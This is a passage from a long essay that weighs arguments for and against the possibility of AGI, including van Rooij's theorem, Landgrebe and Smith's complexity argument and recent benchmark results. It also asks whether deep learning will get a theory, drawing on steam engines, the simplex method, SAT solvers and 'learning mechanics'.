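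An unlearnable part would not be enough anyway, because Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance on average. A very simple program could probably do this on real human behaviour. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of 200 bits, or about 25 characters. There are about 10⁶⁰ strings of that length, so even if a billion billion of them suited a given situation, a random string would be suitable only once in 10⁴² attempts. A program that always replies "Sorry, what do you mean?" might give a suitable reply in one situation in a thousand, which beats chance by a non-negligible margin as long as that rate does not fall too fast for longer situations. Van Rooij and colleagues lowered the standard to make their theorem stronger, and it does so for arbitrary distributions. For human behaviour, however, the standard is so low that it is very hard to believe every existing AI system fails to meet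 it.

Guerzhoy's last barrier to a proof of intractability is inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same local patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs. A proof would probably have to show that no learner has a bias similarly suited to human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such a bias for AGI, but knows of no proof that they can't.

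Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without these qualifications and predict that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. In a footnote they allow that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". Treating image classification as an exception on these grounds cannot save the proof, because the formal problem does not distinguish circumscribed tasks from general ones.

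Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to an NP-hard class. Choosing guests under conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come, but not without Carol" is NP-hard in general. But if each condition involves only two guests, a decision about one guest forces decisions about others, and a computer can quickly follow these to a solution or a contradiction. No one has shown that human behaviour has a structure that makes it easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI is achievable. The Ingenia theorem uses no facts about human behaviour, so it leaves the question open and cannot explain why trained networks learn as much of that behaviour as they do.

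## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that minds cannot be modelled

The Ingenia theorem is about systems that learn from data. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make a broader claim. They hold that no method will ever produce AGI, because mathematics cannot capture the kind of system that a human being is. They published the argument in 2022 and restated it in a second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). It has four premises:

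1. Computers run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. To engineer human-level intelligence, someone would have to emulate the system that produces it in people, which requires an adequate model of that system.
3. The human organism, living in its natural and social surroundings, is a complex system.
4. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.

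They conclude that AGI is impossible, in the way that a perpetual motion machine is.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system in normal operation but becomes complex when it gets out of control. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the book's seven marks of complexity. A complex system evolves, even in the kinds of parts it contains, and its parts interact in ways that depend on what they are. Several physical forces act on it at once. It draws energy from outside and so doesn't settle into equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences can grow large. Finally, it is non-ergodic, the property Landgrebe and Smith rely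 on most.

By the book's definition, a model is adequate if an engineer can use it to build something that meets a given set of requirements, and it may be approximate if the errors do not matter for that purpose. Simon gives the example of space travel, where the equations for several bodies pulling on one another have no general exact solution, but NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid and brought a sample home. Whether the fourth premise is true of minds therefore depends on how much error intelligence can tolerate. Landgrebe and Smith think machines can emulate a mind only partially, and in *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) they compare this to the way a forecast emulates the weather.

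### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if averages over one long run equal averages over all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic, since the average is about 3.5 whether one person rolls it 6,000 times or 6,000 people roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith's essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (9 October 2026) illustrates the opposite case with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round, because he wins about as often as he loses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round.

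If many players start with $100 each, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000. But a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents, and only about one player in seven finishes with more than he started with. The average is high because a few players make enormous fortunes. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to any one player.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. In their view, human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the data a system receives in use will always differ in distribution from its training data. The guarantees of learning theory then no longer apply, and a low training error does not ensure a low error on future data.

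This inference does not hold, because a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag that holds one coin with two heads and one with two tails, and then tosses it forever. Over all possible runs, half the tosses are heads, but in any single run either all of them are or none are. The process is non-ergodic, yet a single toss is enough to predict all the others. Peters's gamble is easy to model too, since one sentence describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simple and say that real complex systems are different because they lack recurrent patterns. If so, the lack of patterns is what prevents learning, and they would have to show separately that human behaviour lacks them, though language, at least, is full of them.

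Landgrebe and Smith are right that the usual guarantees no longer hold when the distribution changes, but a system without a guarantee may still work. A learner that has found the rule for adding whole numbers can add numbers far larger than any in its examples, although no standard bound covers them. How well a learner handles a change in the data depends on whether it has found something that stays the same.

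### Whether a physical brain must be computable

A common objection to arguments of this kind is that the brain is a physical object. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle holds and the brain is a finite physical system, then some computer could in theory do whatever a brain does.

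Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical, but they point out that the principle is an unproved conjecture. They add that a simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state of both the brain, which involves roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings it exchanges energy and information with. Nobody could measure all this. Even one byte per particle would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte drives, and a full quantum description would need vastly more.

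This is a good reason not to expect AGI from a particle-by-particle copy of somebody's brain. But Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once the equations and starting state are known, which is a large concession. The obstacle is missing information, unlike the halting problem, which would remain unsolvable however much people learned. It matters only if a machine needs that information to be intelligent.

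Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would be useless for forecasting, since it would reproduce only a single course of events in an open world. But the simulation would only have to forecast as well as the original brain to be as intelligent. A person's brain also follows a single course of events, and it forecasts the world rather badly.

### Rapaport's reply

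In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith never prove the impossibility they claim. He separates two meanings of "cannot". One is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the other is that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim and give the halting problem as an example of what they mean by mathematical impossibility. But the halting problem is proved unsolvable by contradiction, whereas their evidence is a survey of existing methods and their shortcomings.

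Landgrebe and Smith do consider future mathematics, but they say that modelling minds would require a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and remarks that people could have argued the same way before Newton and Leibniz. He seems to me too generous to future mathematics in only one respect, because chaos will limit long-range prediction whatever methods anyone invents.

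Rapaport's other objection is that AGI may not need very accurate models. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, and Rapaport thinks the cars should be judged by whether they would have fewer serious accidents in total. He also distinguishes reproducing what a brain does from reproducing how it does it. Engineers built aircraft without understanding feathers, and a machine could likewise match the range of human ability without working the way a brain does.

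Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever demanded perfection. They reply that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even how a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met before. Their definition of an adequate model supports this denial, since it allows for approximation. However, they also say in the book that inexact predictions are not good enough for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks, and they don't establish how exact the predictions would have to be.

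Simon then asks how people cope with a complex world. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. People mostly rely on rules of thumb, which a computer can follow too. People do not cope if coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the world, and if it means something less, a computer may not need an adequate model either. Landgrebe and Smith disown the version of their argument that Simon attacks, but they still hold that brains respond suitably to new situations without any preparation.

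Simon also distinguishes modelling a particular brain from producing a mind of the same general kind. Forecasters cannot predict days ahead which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, chaos may prevent anyone from predicting a particular person's choices, but that would not prevent a machine from making choices of similar quality.

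### Models that nobody wrote

The most doubtful step in the argument is from "no one can write the model" to "no machine can have the ability". Developers wrote a training procedure, and gradient descent found parameters that let machines recognise faces and continue conversations fairly well, though nobody had written equations for either ability. Today's language models would not exist if someone had to describe an ability mathematically before a machine could have it.

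Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is an "implicit model", which people make using an optimisation algorithm instead of writing it by hand. It is still a mathematical model, so they think the same limits apply. They accept that such models capture parts of a complex system, such as mostly correct syntax, but deny that any could capture the whole of human cognition. They also accept the universal approximation theorem, but reasonably argue that it does not show that a stable function exists.

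A trained network is a mathematical object, but calling it a model changes what the fourth premise means. If "model" means equations a scientist can write down, the premise has a good deal of support, because people have long tried to write such equations for turbulence, economies and brains, with limited success. If it means any function a computer can run, the premise amounts to saying that no program will ever behave intelligently enough, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The failures of hand-written equations are weak evidence for this second claim.

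Weather forecasting, Landgrebe and Smith's own example, illustrates the difference. In 2023 Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a network trained on about four decades of weather records. It was more accurate than the leading forecast based on physical equations on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers compared. Chaos still limits how far ahead GraphCast can forecast, so implicit models have limits too, but these are not always the same as the limits of the equations people have written.

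Landgrebe and Smith's evidence therefore bears more on whether people can explain minds than on whether they can build them. If a brain has all seven marks of complexity, nobody should expect a short set of equations to predict what a particular person will do next. Laws about averages might still hold, as they do for gases.

### The evidence from benchmarks

Those who expect AGI often point to rising test scores, and Landgrebe and Smith devote much of their essay to attacking this evidence. Their main example is SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 programming problems taken from real projects on GitHub. The best reported scores were near 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found material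 flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data.

A model that has seen the answers will score too high, while a test that rejects correct programs will make a model score too low. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so a system that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. This shows that the test had become a poor measure of ability for models with scores near the top of its range, but not that models cannot program. Landgrebe and Smith themselves note that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review their output carefully.

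They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to resist contamination, on which leading models scored only about 23 per cent at its release in 2025. They acknowledge that part of the gap reflects the test's greater difficulty. But the figure is out of date, since OpenAI reported 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 on the public part of the test in December 2025. OpenAI ran the test itself, and models may by then have seen some of the public code, so the rise may overstate the improvement.

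Other tests have similar weaknesses. Some commercial models could guess incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden from them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith attribute all this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They say that bad benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence but do not prove that it is impossible.

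Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines will fail better tests, in which testers keep the material out of the training data and continually renew it. They believe a machine cannot handle any sequence of tokens that did not appear in its training.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test. It places an AI system in small, unfamiliar interactive environments, and the system has to explore them, work out how they behave, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. At first the results looked much as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch. With software written by hand for one known environment, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent in that environment but zero in an unfamiliar one. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, these two later models did no better, scoring 0.43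 and 0.18 per cent.

The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, connects models to the environments through two sets of software, called harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on this harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

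The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve reasoning between steps and condense long histories. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, since the two models used different harnesses. It also notes that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning setting at "none". Much of the difference between Astra's Provider Adapter and Standard scores therefore comes from how the system stores its past work. The memory features are general, unlike software written for a single environment, so they don't obviously disqualify the result, but the Standard score is fairer for comparing models.

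Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the prediction that machines will fail on unfamiliar material. Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss ARC-AGI-3, although Astra's results came out about a month before their essay. They could reply that a model may have practised on many similar games, and that each environment is a logic system in their sense because it has fixed rules written by a designer. Their example of something no machine will manage is looking after young children in a playground. They also argue that nobody could supply training data for much of human skill, because it operates below the level of consciousness. Success at puzzle games is weak evidence against either claim.

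## Whether theory caught up with steam engines, the simplex method and SAT solvers

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that any future mathematics will make minds tractable. Many AI researchers are more hopeful, because theorists have often explained inventions after engineers got them working. The best-known argument about this began in December 2017 at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, when Ali Rahimi accepted an award with Ben Recht for an older paper. Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy", a collection of tricks that work well but nobody properly understands. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineering had almost always come before theory. His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer.

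Steam engines, the simplex method and SAT solvers all eventually acquired a theory, so they can't show how often theory catches up with practice. A fairer test would include technologies whose theory is still partial or missing.

### Steam engines

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used steam engine, which pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The engine turned only about 0.5 per cent of the heat from its coal into useful work, partly because each stroke cooled the cylinder and fresh steam had to reheat it. In the 1760s James Watt measured how much steam such an engine used and noticed this waste. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder stayed hot, and his engines needed less than half as much coal as Newcomen's. Watt had careful measurements and some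 knowledge of heat, but no general theory of engines.

Sadi Carnot published the first such theory in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. He argued that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures it operates between. Carnot mistakenly treated heat as a fluid that engines do not use up. Rudolf Clausius began correcting this in 1850 and later introduced the concept of entropy.

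Suppose an engine takes heat Q_hot from a boiler at temperature T_hot, passes heat Q_cold to a condenser at temperature T_cold, and does work W. The total amount of energy stays the same, so W = Q_hot − Q_cold. Clausius's second law says that total entropy never falls. A body that gives up heat Q at temperature T loses entropy Q/T, and a body that takes in the same heat gains Q/T. The condenser must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the boiler loses, which means that Q_cold/T_cold is at least Q_hot/T_hot. The engine has to pass on at least Q_hot × T_cold/T_hot as waste heat, so

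efficiency = W/Q_hot ≤ 1 − T_cold/T_hot

Measured from absolute zero (−273 °C), a boiler at 100 °C is at 373 degrees and a condenser at 30 °C is at 303 degrees. An engine running between them can turn at most 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent, of the heat it takes in into work.

Newcomen's engine fell short of this figure by a factor of nearly 40, so engineers could still gain a great deal from better workmanship. They could also see from the formula that a hotter boiler would raise the limit, to 36 per cent at 200 °C, but that replacing steam with another vapour would not. Rudolf Diesel began from Carnot's theory when he proposed a new engine in 1893. His first design needed impractically high pressures, and he had to depart from Carnot's ideal, but his working engine of 1897 turned about a quarter of its fuel's energy into work.

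Even with Carnot's theory, engineers had to learn most of their craft in other ways. His ideal engine would run infinitely slowly and so deliver no power, and the theory is no help in designing a valve or predicting when a boiler will burst.

### The simplex method

The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of making the best use of limited resources. Suppose a workshop earns $3 per table and $2 per chair, and can make at most three tables, three chairs and four items in total each day. On a graph, the possible plans form a polygon with five corners, and one corner is always a best plan. The method starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a more profitable one. Here it goes from making nothing ($0) to three tables ($9), then to three tables and one chair ($11). The next corner, one table and three chairs, would earn only $9, so the method stops.

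This is a local search, but it cannot get stuck at a poor solution, because linear programs are convex. It might still be slow, because with more variables the polygon becomes a polytope, its higher-dimensional equivalent, which can have an enormous number of corners. For example, a cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 while working on planning at the Pentagon. He recalled in *Origins of the Simplex Method* (Dantzig, 1987) that his first idea was to follow edges, and that he rejected it as obviously inefficient. He then pictured the same data in a different geometry and found a method that seemed to need only about m steps for a problem with m equations, which turned out to be the one he had rejected. He also calculated that, if a certain quantity had the average size he expected, 7m steps would reduce the distance from the best value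 a thousandfold.

*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that in practice the number of steps still grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as Dantzig guessed. But Dantzig had no proof, and in 1982 he called the method's power "a constant surprise to me", according to CWI's *Unlocking the mysteries of the simplex algorithm*.

By then there was good reason to be surprised. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty had published problems in n variables where the method visits every corner of a slightly squashed cube, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. In a version with three variables, the aim is to make x₃ as large as possible within these limits:

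- x₁ lies between 0 and 1.
- x₂ lies between x₁/4 and 1 − x₁/4.
- x₃ lies between x₂/4 and 1 − x₂/4.

The method starts with all three variables at 0, and each step switches one variable from its lower limit to its upper limit or back. If it always switches the lowest-numbered variable that will increase x₃, then x₃ takes the values 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and finally 1. This takes seven steps, although switching x₃ first would have reached 1 in a single step. With 50 variables, the same rule needs about 10¹⁵ steps.

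Mathematicians next showed that the simplex method is fast on average for random linear programs, but real ones are not random. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced a compromise called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses any linear program, and the theorist then adds a small random error, of typical size σ, to every number in its constraints. Spielman and Teng proved that the expected number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n, and 1/σ. The method may therefore still be slow on some linear programs, but it is fast on almost all of the programs close to them.

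Their bound grew as σ^(−30) d⁵⁵ n⁸⁶, where σ is the size of the errors, and was far too large to use as a prediction. Making the errors 100 times smaller multiplies it by 10⁶⁰. After two decades of improvements by others, Bach and Huiberts reduced the bound to roughly σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4), which the same change multiplies by only 10. They also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no version of the simplex method can improve on this dependence on σ. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) reported that the leading approach can't get any better, but the theorem proves this only for the dependence on σ.

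Theorists could make this progress because a linear program has a one-line definition: choose x to make c·x as large as possible subject to Ax ≤ b, where A is a table of numbers and b and c are lists. "Every problem", "a random problem", "a slightly altered problem" and "the number of steps" therefore all have exact meanings. Nobody has a comparable definition of a slightly altered version of the world that a language model learns about.

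Even with this advantage, the explanation is incomplete. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the entries in a typical practical table A are non-zero, whereas Spielman and Teng's errors make all of them non-zero. If the errors affect only the entries that were already non-zero, Klee and Minty's example still takes exponentially many steps under a standard rule. The errors also don't represent imprecise data very well. In one real problem, random changes of as little as 0.1 per cent to a constraint's coefficients made the original solution miss the required amount by 150 per cent on average. The coefficients must therefore have been related in ways that independent errors destroy.

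Bach and colleagues started instead from engineering practice, reading the manuals and source code of leading solvers and interviewing developers. They found that solvers deliberately add tiny random amounts to the limits in b, and accept solutions that exceed a limit by about a millionth. Using these features, they proved a polynomial bound on the number of steps without altering A, provided that the numbers are sensibly scaled and the set of possible solutions is not too wide. Their proof still assumes exact arithmetic and a rule for choosing edges that suits the mathematics. The bound grows faster than the number of steps seen in practice, but a user can estimate every quantity in it.

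Engineers had little need to wait for this theory. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves every linear program in polynomial time, but it is too slow for most practical work. Dantzig attributed the simplex method's success largely to luck, because the tables in practical problems happen to be mostly zeros, so each step takes little computation.

### SAT solvers

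SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each variable meets a list of conditions, called clauses, like those in the guest-list puzzle Guerzhoy's comparison suggests. It is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. Yet *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) notes that SAT solvers routinely handle real problems with millions of variables and clauses. Engineers use them for tasks such as checking computer chips and software.

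Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Suppose a solver is looking for a valid guest list for a party. If Ann and Bob both come, Carol and Dave must come too, but Carol and Dave refuse to attend together. The solver guesses that Ann comes, then that Bob does. Carol and Dave must then both come, which is a contradiction. The solver traces the contradiction back to its cause and adds a new clause, "not both Ann and Bob". This clause rules out a quarter of all possible guest lists, however many other guests there are.

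Theorists can explain some of the solvers' failures. The claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, with no two sharing, takes only 420 variables to state, but the number of steps CDCL needs to refute such a claim grows exponentially with the number of holes. As with gradient descent and parity, the successes are harder to explain. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review the main attempts to explain them, four of which appear below.

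| Proposed explanation | Why it could make a formula easy | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Few or many clauses per variable | Random formulas are hardest near the ratio where solutions run out | The ratio says little about how hard industrial formulas are |
| Small width | The clauses link up in a narrow chain or tree, so a program can work along it | Many industrial formulas have large width and are still easy |
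| A small backdoor | Fixing a few variables leaves an easy problem; 20 variables give about a million cases | Industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and backdoor size is a poor guide to running time |
| Communities | Variables form clusters with few links between them, so a solver can work on one cluster at a time | Some formulas with strong communities are very hard |

Communities looked like the most promising explanation, because industrial formulas have much clearer communities than random formulas do, and solvers tend to be faster on formulas with clearer communities. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) concluded that communities alone may not be an adequate explanation, and that probably no single explanation is. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) refined the idea by looking for communities within communities,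 which avoids the known counterexamples. This measure tracks running time more closely, according to *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026), but the theorems about it need strong and unrealistic assumptions.

Singh and colleagues propose "proofdoors" instead. A proofdoor divides a formula with no solution into a series of chunks and places a summary after each one, containing everything that later chunks need. Adding two long numbers on paper is similar, since only the carry passes from one column to the next. The researchers proved that a formula has a proof of polynomial length if its summaries are short, its chunks are simple, and each part of a summary depends on little of the previous summary. These conditions hold for formulas that check that a circuit gives the same result for x + y and y + x in computers' floating-point arithmetic, even though the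 formulas have large width.

This connects a real application to a theorem, but it covers only some kinds of circuit checking. The proof assumes an idealised solver that makes the right choices, and does not show that real solvers do. Dividing a formula badly can make the summaries exponentially long, even when a better division exists. Singh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether the family has proofs of polynomial length. That rules out a complete test for easy formulas, though a good partial explanation could still exist.

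SAT can be defined as compactly as linear programming, so a compact definition is not enough to produce a theory. Theorists also need a realistic description of the formulas that industry produces, which they lack. The lack of a theory does little harm to users, because they can check each answer. If a formula is satisfiable, the solver supplies a solution, and if it is not, many solvers can write a proof for a separate program to verify. The general behaviour of an AI system has no comparable certificate.

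### The alchemy dispute

Rahimi had not quite demanded theory, although LeCun defended deep learning as if he had. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote "I don't think the problem is one of theory" and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help newcomers. He and Recht added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that rigor mainly meant better experiments, with the controls a physicist would use. They admired batch normalisation, a technique that rescales quantities inside a network during training, but said nobody understood why it worked.

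The addendum also concedes that one of their examples of fragile training was only a software bug. A change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, so the program divided by zero. Their more lasting point was that developers adjust networks until gradient descent can train them. A better optimiser may then do worse on new data, because nobody has adjusted the networks to suit it. If so, theorists may learn little by studying the training method alone. Bach and colleagues similarly found that software details earlier theorists had ignored were useful in their proof about the simplex method.

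LeCun had a stronger argument about the harm of insisting on theory. He recalled that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because they preferred methods with guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. The simplex method supports his argument, since anyone who had given it up in 1972 because of Klee and Minty's example would have lost the best practical method available.

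LeCun's history is less reliable. Turing's theory of computation came before electronic stored-program computers, and James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves about two decades before Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s. LeCun counts radio as an example of engineering coming before theory because it preceded information theory, but almost any technology precedes some theory about it.

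LeCun's list also has a selection effect, because it includes five technologies that later acquired a theory but doesn't show how many never did. Five out of six would make the prospects for deep learning look good, but five out of 50 would make them look poor. The list omits SAT solvers and general anaesthesia, which surgeons have used since the 1840s and whose mechanism scientists still debate. However, such technologies may still acquire a theory, as the steam engine did after 1820.

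*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) adds cryptography to the successes, comparing the field to alchemy before Claude Shannon, and later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave it a theory. The dispute was still going in 2024, when Zico Kolter gave a talk called *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

It helped Carnot and Clausius that they needed only a few measurable quantities, such as heat, work and temperature, which mean the same thing in every engine. Deep learning researchers can likewise measure a network's loss, size, training data and computing power. They can also read every parameter and repeat many experiments almost exactly, which no steam engineer could do. Scaling laws describe regular relationships between some of these quantities, and advocates of learning mechanics hope to build on them. Deep learning is also important in practice, which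 LeCun thinks a complicated subject must be before theorists will take it up.

Deep learning has only some of the properties that made the simplex method tractable. Its architectures and training rules have short, exact definitions, but nobody has such a definition for the data. SAT solving has a similar gap, since theorists know exactly what the algorithm does but can't describe the inputs that matter in practice. Training a large network is also a nonconvex problem, unlike linear programming.

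The precedent of steam favours a theory of general limits. Carnot's limit applies to every heat engine because it depends only on the temperatures of the heat source and the heat sink. A comparable theory of deep learning might give the minimum data or computing power needed to reach a given loss, without explaining what a particular network has learned or how it will behave.

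## Learning mechanics, the 2026 case that a theory is coming

In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues, argued that a theory of neural networks is already emerging, and called it "learning mechanics". The theory is meant to leave out most of a network's details, just as Carnot found his limit by ignoring nearly everything about an engine except heat, work and temperature. The name had appeared in 2025 in *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics*, which described the field's successes as "notable but few".

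Learning mechanics would study how gradients move a network's parameters during training, much as mechanics in physics studies how forces move objects. It would predict aggregate quantities such as the loss, not the value of each parameter. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions about typical cases to rigorous bounds on the worst case. They expect the theory to fail for many small or hand-built networks, presumably including the ones that Abbe and Sandon laid out as computers. Worst-case results such as NP-hardness therefore do not count against the theory, and neither does irreducibility in the details, provided that the averages are regular.

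*Thoughts on Learning Mechanics*, an essay by a researcher in the area, argues for optimism on the grounds that deep learning researchers start with the exact rules, as Nguyen also observed, whereas physicists usually found special cases of a law before the general one. These researchers lack a simple account of what the rules do on a large scale, but Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such accounts exist.

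### Exact learning curves

Theorists can work out the learning curves of some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several tables of numbers in turn, with nothing nonlinear in between. It has little practical use because a single table could compute the same thing. Its training is complicated, though, because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived exact learning curves for a version with one hidden layer, assuming uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights.

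Consider one pattern that links inputs to outputs with strength s. The network represents it with a weight a in the first layer and b in the second, and has learned it once ab = s. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If the two start out equal, their product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and the solution is

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

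where u₀ is the starting value and the learning rate sets the unit of time. If s is 1 and u₀ is 0.001, then u is only 0.007 at time 1 and 0.05 at time 2. It then climbs to 0.29, 0.75 and 0.96 at times 3, 4 and 5. An observer would see a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement, although the training rule never changed. A pattern four times as strong is half learned at time 1.04 instead of 3.45, so the network picks up patterns one after another, starting with the strongest.

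Saxe and his co-authors tested the formula on data with a tree-like structure, like the division of living things into plants and animals and then finer groups. It was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights and for nonlinear networks on the same task. They warned that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depended on the problem. According to Simon and colleagues, ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but no unified solvable model yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters.

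### Networks of infinite width

Physicists often simplify a large system by treating it as infinite. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, did this with a network's width, the number of units in each hidden layer. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on one example, x′, affects the output on another, x. It multiplies the two outputs' sensitivities to each parameter and adds up the results. If K is 2, the step size is 0.1, and the output on x′ is too low by 1, a step on x′ raises the output on x by about 0.2.

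In an ordinary network, K shifts as the parameters change. Jacot and his co-authors proved that as the width goes to infinity, K approaches a function that stays constant throughout training and depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the scale of the starting weights. With squared error, each independent pattern in the data then has its own rate λ, and the error on it shrinks as e^(−λt). At time 5, a pattern with a rate of 1 has 0.7 per cent of its starting error left, while one with a rate of 0.1 still has 61 per cent. If the slow patterns are mostly noise, it makes sense to stop training at about that point, which practitioners already did and called early stopping.

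However, such a network learns no new features. Simon and colleagues say that this limit often overestimates how much data real networks need. Theorists later found another infinite-width limit, in which networks do learn features. In this limit, the last layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width, so the other weights must move further to produce the same output.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment that shows the difference in a finite network. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions that the three units used, which a theorist who had studied only the first version would have missed.

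Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, as a weather model's grid is to continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would refute it. They also note that an infinite network can fit a fixed amount of data perfectly, so it can't be used to explain how loss falls with size. Explaining that will probably require limits in which the data and the network grow together. One sceptic, commenting on the post *The Paper That Killed Deep Learning Theory*, became slightly more hopeful after reading some of this work on feature-learning limits.

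### Scaling laws

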